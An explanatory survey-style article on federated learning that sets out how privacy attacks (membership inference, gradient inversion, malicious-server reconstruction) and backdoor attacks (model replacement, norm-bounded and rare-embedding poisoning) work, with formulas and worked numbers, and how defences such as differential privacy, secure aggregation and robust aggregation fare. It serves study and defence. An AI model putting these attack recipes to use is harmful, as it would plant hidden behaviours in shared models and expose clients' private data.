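# How Privacy Attacks and Backdoor Attacks Interact in Federated Learning

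## Federated learning, its two threats and the main defences

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's weights, called the update. The server combines the updates into a new global model and sends it out for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since typed messages and photos are good training data but also private.

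*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings for federated learning. In cross-device training, millions of phones are available and 50 to 5,000 of them work on any one round. In cross-silo training, 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, take part, usually in every round. A phone will probably join a given training task only once, so a malicious hospital gets many more chances to attack than a malicious phone.

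Federated learning creates two threats. Clients compute their updates from private data, so anyone who reads the updates or the finished model may learn something about that data. The server doesn't see how clients compute their updates, so a client can send one that plants a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in the model everyone shares.

### One round of training

In Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the server starts a round by picking a random subset of the clients and sending them the current weights $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

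$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples that the participating clients hold together. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, also give the version with updates, where $\Delta w_k$ is the change that client $k$ made:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta w_k$$

For example, a model has a single weight, now at 1.00, and three clients. Client A has 100 examples and computes a change of +0.4 to the weight. Client B has 300 and computes −0.2, and client C has 600 and computes +0.1. Their shares of the data are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the new weight is 1.00 + 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.06 = 1.04. Training a real model repeats this sum for millions of weights.

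The formula is vulnerable because clients report their own $n_k$. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a client can lie about this number. If A claims 9,100 examples, its share of the average rises from 10% to 91%.

If each client takes just one gradient step before sending its update, the method is called FedSGD, and the update is the gradient times a known constant. This is the easiest case for an attacker trying to reconstruct the client's data from the update.

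### Three ways to read private data

CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), from a series by a UK government body and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts privacy attacks by whether they target the updates during training or the trained model afterwards. Protecting the updates gives "input privacy" and protecting the model gives "output privacy", and a system can have one without the other.

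Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained on one clinic's patient list, a successful attack reveals that someone was a patient there. Models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so a record on which the model's error (its loss) is unusually low was probably in the training data. The attacker needs a candidate record and some access to a model that may have trained on it. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how federated learning gives participants this access, since each round the server receives every client's local model and the clients receive the global model. The strongest attacks track a record's loss throughout training, so defences that only reduce overfitting in the final model do little against them.

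A 2025 NIST exercise on genomic data shows that a server can infer membership with much less access. Four clients trained models to predict the seed-coat colour of soybeans from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker could only query each client's model, but had one client colluding with it. de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, trained seven simple attack models on the answers. Their scores and the record's loss then went into a further model, which learned how to weigh them from the colluding client's records. This entry ranked first against the unprotected models and against models with a very weak form of the privacy noise described below, where it still found a measurable signal. The setting favours the attacker, because models trained on so many features and so few plants are prone to severe overfitting, which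 the attack exploits.

Membership inference attacks also apply to federated language models. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. It uses the gradients a client uploads to judge whether a sample was in that client's data in the current round.

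Property inference attacks try to learn a general trait of a data set. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the example of inferring the gender ratio of the training data from a model that classifies race. The attacker trains "shadow" models on its own data sets with different ratios, queries them all, and trains a classifier to predict the ratio in a model's training data from the model's outputs. The attacker therefore needs query access and some similar data, but not access to updates. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) formally defines the task as distinguishing whether a subgroup makes up a fraction $t_0$ of the data or a larger fraction $t_1$. When $t_0 = 0$, the attacker is testing whether the subgroup is present at all.

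*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that inferring a property of a data set, such as a ratio, is mostly not a privacy problem, because a ratio is not a fact about any particular person. It makes an exception for federated learning. If the client is a phone that holds its owner's health measurements, a property of the data set is also a property of the owner.

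Gradient inversion is the most ambitious of the three, because it tries to reconstruct the training examples themselves. The usual method is a guessing game. The attacker starts from a dummy input $x$, often random noise, runs it through the model, computes the gradient it would have produced, and compares that with the gradient the client really sent. Then it adjusts the dummy to shrink the difference, and repeats:

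$$\arg\min_{x,y}\; d\big(\nabla L(x,y),\, \nabla L(x^*,y^*)\big)$$

where $(x^*, y^*)$ is the client's true example with its label, $L$ the training loss and $d$ a measure of distance. The attacker needs the client's update and also the model that produced it. Wei and colleagues stress this last point: without a model to run backwards, the attacker has no way to improve the guess. The server has both as a matter of course.

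*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists gradient inversion attacks that work on large batches, accumulate leakage over many rounds, or target text. But for images and a server that follows the protocol, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found much less leakage than early demonstrations had led people to expect. Their tests strongly favoured the attacker, with a single image per update, one local step and the correct label provided. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard ImageNet form, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise. An older network, a variant of ResNet-18, did leak. The tests used one target image per setting and did not include an attacker with a trained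 model of what likely images look like. Valadi and colleagues also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they could break.

A server that tampers with the model poses a different threat. If a single record $x$ activates a neuron in the first layer of a network, the gradient of the neuron's weights is some number $g$ times $x$, and the gradient of its bias is $g$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$ exactly. For $x = (3, 5)$ and $g = 0.2$, the server receives (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and the division returns (3, 5). When several records activate the neuron, the division yields only a weighted average of them, so large batches used to offer some protection.

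*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that removes much of the guesswork from reconstructing training data. A malicious server chooses the model's weights and biases so that neurons divide the input space into parallel slices, and it keeps dividing until each slice holds one record. An algebraic test certifies that a slice holds exactly one record, so the attacker knows which reconstructions are correct even though no one could tell by looking at the numbers. The attack recovers exact records from large batches of tabular data.

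The attack assumes that clients run the model they receive without checking it, but Valadi and colleagues cite work showing that clients can detect such tampering. An honest server can still pose a threat in settings they did not test. According to the review in *No More Guessing*, algebraic attacks that do not alter the model work on batches of up to 200 records, provided the batch is smaller than the number of input features.

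Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict readmission after heart failure. The project went no further after the national privacy authority concluded that the local weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion.

### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs while it works normally on others. The feature that activates the backdoor, called the trigger, can be a pattern of pixels that the attacker has to add to an image at test time, or something that occurs in ordinary inputs. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), an image model classified cars with a racing stripe as birds, and a keyboard model completed certain sentences with a word the attacker had chosen. Researchers measure a backdoor's effect by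 the attack success rate, the share of backdoor test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output.

The attacker begins with poisoned local data. In the image experiments, each training batch of 64 images contained 20 backdoor images labelled "bird", and the rest were normal. The normal images teach the model to tell the two apart and keep its ordinary accuracy up, so that nobody notices the attack.

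Poisoned data alone does not get far, because averaging shrinks the attacker's contribution and honest updates in later rounds wear away what is left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore scale the update up before sending it. They write the server's rule as

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (L_i - G^t)$$

with $G$ the global model, $L_i$ the local models, $N$ the number of clients and $\eta$ the server's learning rate. The attacker wants $G^{t+1}$ to equal its own backdoored model $X$. Near the end of training the honest updates point in various directions and roughly cancel, so the attacker can drop them from the equation and solve for the model to submit:

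$$\tilde{L} \approx \frac{N}{\eta}(X - G^t) + G^t$$

In model replacement, the attacker multiplies its change by the factor that averaging will divide it by. In the small example above, suppose A wants the weight to end at 1.30. A's update counts for a tenth of the average, so A sends +3.0 where an honest client would send +0.3. The contributions of B and C happen to cancel (−0.06 and +0.06), so the new weight is 1.00 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.30.

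The 2018 experiments used a factor of 100. One malicious client in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The success rate then slowly declined. In the image task, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned data.

Later attacks are subtler, since an update a hundred times too long is easy to spot. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several: splitting a trigger among colluding clients, choosing rare inputs that honest data hardly cover, and writing the backdoor into weights that honest clients seldom change, so that it lasts.

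### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) puts a limit on what anyone can infer from the output of a computation. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two data sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one unit of data, and any set $A$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D_1) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D_2) \in A] + \delta$$

Any output would have been nearly as likely without that unit, so an observer can learn little about the unit from it. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, set to 0.00001 in the NIST exercise.

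The differential privacy guarantee weakens exponentially as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an output can be about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, and at $\varepsilon = 200$ it has 87 digits, so the formal guarantee gives no meaningful protection. Noise at that level can still disrupt a weak attack. In the NIST exercise, a standard baseline attack collapsed at $\varepsilon = 200$, but de Carvalho Bertoli's combined attack did not.

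In training, the usual recipe is DP-SGD, which adds two steps to gradient descent. Clipping comes first: whoever computes the gradient $g$ of a record scales it down if it is longer than a bound $C$,

$$\bar{g} = g / \max\!\left(1, \frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{C}\right)$$

so that with $C = 5$ the gradient (6, 8), of length 10, becomes (3, 4). After clipping, no single record can shift the sum of the gradients by more than $C$ when someone adds or removes it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to $C$ then drowns out a shift of that size. For a batch of $b$ records the result is

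$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{b}\Big(\sum_x \bar{g}(x) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_m^2 C^2 I)\Big)$$

where the multiplier $\sigma_m$ sets the strength of the protection. Clipping and noise also restrain a malicious client that submits to them, which is why some researchers count DP among the defences against backdoors.

The phrase "federated learning with DP" doesn't specify who adds the noise. In central DP, clients send clean updates to a trusted server, which adds noise to the sum. In local DP, each client adds noise before sending its update, so the server never sees a clean one. Local DP reduces accuracy because the noise accumulates across clients. If 100 clients each add as much noise as a trusted server would have added once, the sum has ten times as much noise, since the standard deviation of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources.

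What the noise protects also depends on what counts as "one unit" in the definition. Record-level DP hides the presence of any single record and clips each record's gradient. Client-level DP hides everything that one client holds and clips the client's whole update. Record-level protection makes sense for a hospital, where a record is a patient. It may not make sense for a phone, since it hides any one message but not a habit that shows up across a thousand messages.

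In differential privacy (DP), who adds the noise and whether it protects records or clients are independent choices. Li and colleagues study noise that clients add to protect records, while the participant-level DP that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested protects clients. A value of $\varepsilon$ from one of these settings means little in the other.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Each client adds random masks to its update, and the masks cancel in the sum. The protocol goes back to *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016). *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) works through an easy-to-follow example with three clients.

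Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 7, 2 and 5, and all sums are modulo 100, so that 0 follows 99. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 31 for A and B, 58 for A and C, and 90 for B and C. In each pair, the client whose letter comes first adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sends (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +31 +58 | 96 |
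| B | 2 | −31 +90 | 61 |
| C | 5 | −58 −90 | 57 |

The server adds 96, 61 and 57 and gets 214, which is 14 modulo 100, the true sum. Each message alone looks like a random number. In practice, each pair of clients agrees only on a short seed, which both expand into a mask as long as the update.

When a phone drops out, the masks no longer cancel. If A disappears, the server holds 61 + 57 = 118 and is missing A's masks. To prepare for this, the clients split their keys into shares and give these to one another. With enough shares, the server can rebuild A's masks, 31 and 58. Adding them to 118 gives 207, which wraps around to 7, the sum of the remaining clients' values, 2 + 5.

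But if A was only slow and its message of 96 arrives late, the server could remove 31 and 58 and read A's update. To prevent this, each client also adds a mask of its own. The other clients release the shares for a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or the shares for its own mask if it stayed, but never both.

In the original protocol, every client shares a secret with every other, so the server's work grows with the square of the number of clients, $N$. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later protocol reduces this to the order of $N \log N$ by pairing each client with only a few random neighbours. LightSecAgg rebuilds one combined mask however many clients drop out, and ran 8.5 to 12.7 times as fast as the original in tests with up to 200 clients.

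Secure aggregation provides only input privacy. It hides individual updates from the server, but their sum and the global model can still leak information about the training data. It also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for backdoors.

### Defences against backdoors

Most backdoor defences check each update individually and discard or weaken the unusual ones. Their effectiveness depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) test defences against a worst-case attacker, who knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending their own. They trained an image classifier with 20 clients and counted how many malicious clients it took to break each defence. A real attacker is unlikely to know this much, so the results show where a defence can fail, but not how often it will.

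Norm bounding clips every update to a maximum length, which prevents the crude form of model replacement. An attacker can still send an update of exactly the maximum length every time. A single attacker among 20 clients reached a success rate of 90% this way.

Krum adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total, assuming that honest updates lie close together. Multi-Krum keeps several updates. An attacker who can simulate the rule can move its update just close enough to the honest average for Krum to accept it. Again, one malicious client was enough for the attack to reach a 97% success rate.

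FLAME clusters updates by the angle between them, discards the outliers, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. Two malicious clients got a backdoor past FLAME about 56% of the time, and eight did so 98% of the time. FreqFed first transforms each update into frequencies, then clusters the updates by their core frequency components.

DeepSight checks the predictions of a client's model as well as its parameters, in part by measuring how far those predictions diverge from the global model's on an auxiliary data set. FLShield and CrowdGuard have other clients test candidate models on their own data and vote on whether the models look malicious. Li and colleagues describe these methods and test most of them, but Fenaux and colleagues do not test their attacker against any of the three or against FreqFed.

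Fenaux and colleagues think the failures have a common cause. Filters and bounds catch updates that are far from the honest average but miss those close to it. Repairing the model afterwards, by training it a little more on clean data, has the opposite weakness, because it removes faint backdoors but leaves strong ones. They therefore combine the two approaches, and their three best combinations held up in every test they ran, even against the attacker who sees everything. For this, the server needs access to the individual updates and a small set of clean data, 2,000 images in the main case.

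The table sets out the adversaries that the literature assumes. The rows are not exclusive, and a server may well collude with a client.

| Adversary | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with access to the finished model | The model's answers, sometimes its weights | Only its own queries |
| Honest-but-curious client | The global model in the rounds it joins, and its own data | Nothing |
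| Honest-but-curious server | Every client's update and every global model | Nothing |
| The same server under secure aggregation | The sum of the updates and every global model | Nothing |
| Server colluding with a client, as in the NIST exercise | Answers of each client's model, and which records the colluding client holds | Only its own queries |
| Malicious server, as in Diana and colleagues | Every client's update | The weights it sends to clients |
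| Malicious client | The global model in the rounds it joins, and its own data | Its data, its training and its update |
| Colluding malicious clients | As above, plus one another's data and updates | All their updates, in concert |
| Full-information attacker, as in Fenaux and colleagues | Every honest update before it sends its own, and the server's defence | The updates of the clients it controls |

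## Why privacy attacks and backdoor attacks are studied apart

Most research on these threats uses a different adversary for each. The adversary in privacy research is usually the server, which reads every update but follows the protocol. Backdoor research usually places the attacker at a client, which can send any update but sees little beyond the global model.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) complained in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that researchers had typically considered security and privacy separately. This is their own reading of the field, and they give no count. The reasons for the split are even harder to document. A few authors explain why they leave an adversary out, but any other explanation, including the argument below about easier proofs, is a judgement based on how papers are built, not on evidence about how researchers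 choose their problems.

### The case for separate study

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the server, which sees each client's model, may learn both that a patient's record was in the training data and which hospital it came from. A client would struggle to identify the hospital without extra knowledge.

Privacy attackers and backdoor attackers also have different motives. In discussing attacks on the model, Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, in *Achieving security and privacy in federated learning systems* (2021), assume that the server is honest or at worst curious, because a rational operator has no interest in damaging its own model. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), also leave a compromised server out of their chapter on attacks,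 but because the remedy would be a proof that the server ran the training correctly, and they think research on such proofs is much the same for an ordinary data centre.

Privacy attacks threaten confidentiality and backdoors threaten integrity, and either kind of attack can succeed without doing the other's harm. For example, an attacker can extract a patient's record from an update without changing any predictions. The two are also measured differently, with no natural way to convert between the measures. Song and colleagues score membership inference by its "advantage", which is twice the accuracy above random guessing, so an attack that is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. Backdoor researchers report the attack success rate and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

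Privacy attacks and backdoor attacks can also differ in when they work best. Wei and colleagues observe that gradient inversion recovers much more from the gradients of early rounds than from those of later rounds. Model replacement, a backdoor attack, works best near the end of training.

The best argument for studying the two attacks separately is that proofs of differential privacy (DP) don't require a theory of backdoors. DP protects any one unit of data regardless of what the rest contains, even if the rest is poisoned. If whoever clips and adds noise does it correctly, the guarantee protects an honest client even when every other client is malicious.

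Results about integrity can be just as self-contained. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues reproduce a lemma with a one-line proof. The calculation is the one behind model replacement, except that it keeps the other clients' updates instead of assuming that they cancel. Suppose the server combines the updates $\delta_u$ in a weighted sum $\sum_u \alpha_u \delta_u$, and malicious client $m$ wants the result to be some vector $T$. It sends

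$$\delta_m = \frac{1}{\alpha_m}\Big(T - \sum_{u \neq m} \alpha_u \delta_u\Big)$$

and the sum comes out as $T$. A single client can therefore control any linear rule if it knows what the others send. Near convergence, when updates change little between rounds, it can estimate their sum from the previous round. The proof involves no assumption about what the updates reveal.

### How surveys and defences divide the subject

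*Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) covers threat models first, then privacy attacks and their defences, then poisoning attacks and their defences. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has two chapters on integrity, two on privacy, and then a short section on "hybrid" defences against both kinds of attack. *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2023) pairs each attack with its own remedy, such as DP for membership inference and model inspection or fine-tuning for backdoors.

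Other surveys cover a single threat, such as backdoors (Nguyen and colleagues) or membership inference (Bai and colleagues). But surveys put the two threats in separate chapters at least as often as they leave one out. Of the nine earlier surveys that Bai and colleagues compare with their own, four cover both privacy and either security or robustness. Wei and colleagues examine noise as a defence against both data leakage and poisoning, but they analyse the two threats one after the other.

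The same division appears in the defences. A filter such as Krum compares individual updates, so the server has to see them and can also try gradient inversion on them. Anyone who uses the filter therefore assumes that the server will not attempt this.

Standard secure aggregation has the opposite weakness, because the masks cancel no matter what value a client submits. In the earlier example with three clients, A had an update of 7 and sent the masked message 96. If A masked 57 instead, it would send 46, and the server would compute a total of 64 instead of 14. None of the three messages would look unusual. The lemma above applies here too, since secure aggregation delivers a sum and one client can control a sum.

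### The open problem of 2019 and what is still missing

Kairouz and colleagues also put privacy in one chapter and attacks in the next, but they end the attacks chapter with a short section on the tension between privacy and robustness. They write that secure aggregation generally makes it harder to defend against malicious clients.

They saw a partial solution for clipping. A client can attach a range proof, a cryptographic proof that a hidden value lies within certain bounds, to show that the length of its update is within the limit. Making such proofs efficient enough was still a research problem.

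Other defences were harder to reconcile with secure aggregation, because many robust rules are non-linear and secure aggregation was designed for linear ones. For example, updates of 7, 2 and 5 have the same sum as updates of 12, 1 and 1, but the first set has a median of 5 and the second a median of 1. A server that knows only the sum therefore cannot work out the median. One group had approximated the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, by running secure aggregation a handful of times. But nobody knew in general which rules could run under secure aggregation.

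Kairouz and colleagues similarly asked whether federated systems could use two defences from centralised training without losing privacy. These defences remove suspicious training records or prune neurons that stay inactive on clean data, and both generally need the clients' data or something resembling it. The researchers concluded that protecting participants' identities can conflict with detecting the malicious ones, and that the techniques proposed by then were not practical.

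Two years later, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues criticised this overview for treating privacy and security "independently". That's a little unfair, given the section just described, but they do see a stronger conflict between the two, arguing that secure aggregation disables the server's countermeasures and makes attacks undetectable. This is too strong as a general claim, since range proofs can enforce clipping and the server can still test the global model.

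They are almost as pessimistic about DP. It leaves individual updates visible, but they hold that serious protection needs $\varepsilon$ below 1, and every round uses up some of that budget. If the losses are simply added, a total of 1 over 100 rounds leaves 0.01 per round, and they conclude that the noise this requires is incompatible with reasonable accuracy. However, simple addition overstates the total privacy loss, and Guo and colleagues describe accounting methods that track it more tightly and so need less noise.

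Blanco-Justicia and colleagues suggest a different compromise, in which clients forward one another's updates so the server can inspect each update without knowing whose it is. This helps only if the data behind the update does not itself identify a person.

Guo and colleagues report that defences against one type of attack don't carry over directly to the other. Yet each of the five open problems at the end of their survey concerns a single threat. These problems include certified defences against backdoors and the loss of accuracy caused by DP.

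For machine learning in general, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how a defence against one risk affects the others. They found that earlier work had looked at one risk, one defence or one interaction at a time. They reported no work on how outlier removal, in which they include robust aggregation, affects data reconstruction or property inference. The effect of DP on poisoning was also unsettled. Some studies suggested that DP makes models more robust, but another attributed the improvement to the choice of clipping bound and noise level. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing such interactions, reports that there is still no comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind them, such as model size and data set size.

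Some research now studies the two threats together, though gaps remain. *Your Privacy My Cloak* presents backdoor attacks on federated learning with differential privacy, and cites a 2023 conference paper on the connections between privacy and certified robustness. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) presents a design for both privacy and Byzantine robustness, and theorists have proved results about a trilemma between privacy, robustness and accuracy.

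### Where separation fails

Studying the two attacks separately is a mistake when a defence against one attacker changes what the other can see or do. Song and colleagues measured such an effect outside federated learning, in six training methods that protect models against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model). All six made membership inference easier. Compared with an undefended model, the attacker's advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on a set of face images, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 2 times on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

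These defences train the model to keep its prediction constant in a small region around each training example, which gives each example more influence on the model. They also widen the gap in accuracy between training data and new data, which membership inference exploits. One robust CIFAR-10 model classified 99% of its training images and 87% of new ones correctly, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary model. The experiment did not involve backdoors, so it shows only that a security defence can weaken privacy in a way its designers never measured.

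Outlier removal may be a closer parallel. Models tend to memorise unusual records, which are the most exposed to membership inference. According to Duddu and colleagues, removing these records and retraining arguably makes matters worse, because the model then memorises other records that used to be safer. A federated filter instead discards a client's update for a round and leaves the client's data in place. Researchers would need to test separately whether this also shifts exposure to other records.

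The two threats may also have a common cause. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain many of these interactions. In the studies they review, both poisoning and membership inference get easier as the model gets larger and as the data contain more rare cases. If that holds in federated learning, changing the model's size would affect both threats, even if the designer was considering only one.

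Some defences belong to both fields. Kairouz and colleagues note that clipping updates and adding noise to restrain malicious clients is the same procedure a server uses to train with DP. The noise therefore affects both privacy and robustness, whichever the operator intended, and an evaluation of only one misses its effect on the other.

Proofs that hold for each part of a system can also fail when the parts are combined. The DP guarantee for a trusted server depends on limiting how far one client can move the sum of the updates. If the server first runs a filter that compares updates with one another, one client's update can affect which others the filter keeps. The sum may then move by more than the clipping bound, and noise that was sufficient without the filter may no longer be enough.

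The division by adversary fails completely when one party both reads and writes. The malicious server described earlier tampers with the weights it sends out in order to reconstruct records. Clients can do both too. In an attack that Bai and colleagues describe, a client changes the model to raise its loss on a chosen record, the reverse of normal training, and uploads the result. The loss then stays high unless another client holds the record and lowers the loss again by training on it.

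An attacker can send a poisoned update to learn something private. Bai and colleagues list both anomaly detection and secure aggregation as defences against membership inference. If the server looks for anomalies in individual updates, secure aggregation hides the attacker's update from it, so the two defences can conflict even in a system whose operator cares only about privacy.

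## The view that privacy noise also weakens backdoors

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one client or record can change the trained model. Because a backdoor attacker needs a few clients to change the model a lot, the clipping and noise that an operator adds for privacy should also make backdoors harder to plant. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes the general intuition that a model should resist both privacy attacks and poisoning if changing one sample hardly affects it.

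Privacy noise weakens backdoors most reliably when the server itself clips the updates and adds the noise. The protection fails when malicious clients can skip those steps, and it usually lowers the model's accuracy even when the server performs them.

### How a limit on influence restrains an attacker

Client A in the earlier example sent +3.0 to move a weight from 1.00 to 1.30. If the server clips every update to a length of 0.5, the honest changes of −0.2 and +0.1 stay the same, but A's shrinks to +0.5. A's update counts for a tenth of the average, so the weight ends at 1.05. If the server then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, it becomes hard to tell whether A moved the weight at all.

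However, A can take part in many rounds. Over 100 rounds, it can push the model in the same direction 100 times, while independent noise adds up to only ten times its size in one round. The privacy loss $\varepsilon$ grows over the rounds for the same reason.

The definition of DP covers every possible outcome of training, including "the model classifies this striped car as a bird", so it also limits the chance that a backdoor succeeds. Suppose training without the attacker produces such a model 1% of the time, and $\delta$ is close to zero. With one malicious client, client-level DP then limits that chance to 1% times $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 20% at $\varepsilon = 3$. Above about $\varepsilon = 4.6$, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restrains the attacker. The calculation doesn't depend on how the attacker built the update.

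Some of the early tests of this idea used centralised training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that Ma and colleagues (2019) studied DP as a defence against poisoning in theory and in practice, and that Hong and colleagues (2020) showed that off-the-shelf DP-SGD can defend against it. Hong and colleagues noticed that poisoning makes gradients longer and points them in a different direction from clean ones. Clipping removes the extra length, and noise blurs the difference in direction. In centralised training, whoever trains the model also clips the gradients, and the attacker controls only some of the records. A federated client runs its own training, so somebody has to make sure the clipping limits apply to it.

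### Clipping and "weak" differential privacy

Early results in federated learning were discouraging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2018 that their own backdoor attack still worked against client-level DP when the attacker controlled 50 of 1,000 participants in a single round. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, because a backdoored model lies far from the current global model. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

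A year later, in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) dropped the privacy guarantee and looked for an amount of clipping and noise that would stop a backdoor without doing such damage. They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 3,383 writers as clients and 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in earlier tests, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

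The attacker knows the server's norm bound and trains a backdoored update that still fits within it after scaling. If 30 clients hold equal amounts of data, the scaling factor is 30, so a bound of 3 limits the update's length to 0.1 before scaling. With one attacker in every round, this bound stopped the attack and had almost no effect on the main task, because about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) reports that the backdoor's success rate fell from 89% to 5%.

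A bound of 5 was too loose to work alone, but it worked better when the server also added a little Gaussian noise. Sun and colleagues call this combination "weak" differential privacy and say that privacy is not their goal. They also warn that their attacker may not have found the best update within the bound.

Neither defence gives real privacy. Norm bounding involves no randomness, and a clipped gradient still points in the same direction as the original. In the earlier example of a record passing through a neuron, a client that halves both gradients sends (0.3, 0.5) and 0.1, and dividing the first by the second still recovers the record, (3, 5). Weak DP adds noise, but too little for the number of rounds. If each round has an $\varepsilon$ of 1, simple addition gives a total of 300 after 300 rounds.

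The good results against backdoors did not extend to every attack either. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues answered the 2019 paper's title in the subtitle of *Attack of the Tails*, "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". In separate tests, *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) found that defences including norm clipping and weak DP reduced backdoors but did not eliminate them.

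Later attacks need updates with smaller norms. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) poisons only a text model's embeddings of a few rare words. When clipping and weak DP were set to levels that left clean accuracy intact, the backdoor's final success rate was nearly as high as without them. Doubling the noise noticeably reduced performance on the main task, but the backdoor still succeeded about 75% of the time.

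The right clipping bound also depends on the data. *FTA* (2023) reports that clipping worked against earlier attacks on three image data sets but failed on FEMNIST, a handwriting data set. Honest updates in round 10 had a length of about 1.2 on FEMNIST, compared with 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, so a bound high enough for honest updates also allowed large malicious ones. The FTA attack, which uses flexible triggers and much shorter updates, had a success rate above 98% on FEMNIST despite the clipping.

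### Noise strong enough for privacy

Naseri and colleagues asked whether strong differential privacy (DP) could stop both backdoor and privacy attacks. In their local DP, each client runs DP-SGD to protect individual records, while their central DP protects whole clients.

In the main EMNIST test, each of 2,400 clients had 100 images. The server picked 24 clients per round, one of them malicious. The attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of its images white and labelled them all as 0. The other backdoors made the model classify red cars as cats (CIFAR-10, 100 clients), complete sentences about London with chosen words (Reddit comments, 51,548 clients), and rate tweets containing "I feel great" as negative (Sentiment140, 660,120 clients). Training ran for 300 rounds, and the results are averages of five runs.

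The table gives the backdoor's success rate under each defence, with accuracy on the main task in the last column. All figures are percentages. The value of $\varepsilon$ was 3 on EMNIST and between 1.2 and 2.8 elsewhere.

| Data set | No defence | Norm bounding | Weak DP | Local DP | Central DP | Main task: no defence / local DP / central DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 88 | 37 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 92 / 62 / 78 |
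| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 26 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 84 / 67 / 78 |
| Reddit (first sentence) | 83 | 62 | 57 | 45 | 40 | 19 / 15 / 16 |
| Sentiment140 | 95 | 43 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 80 / 58 / 55 |

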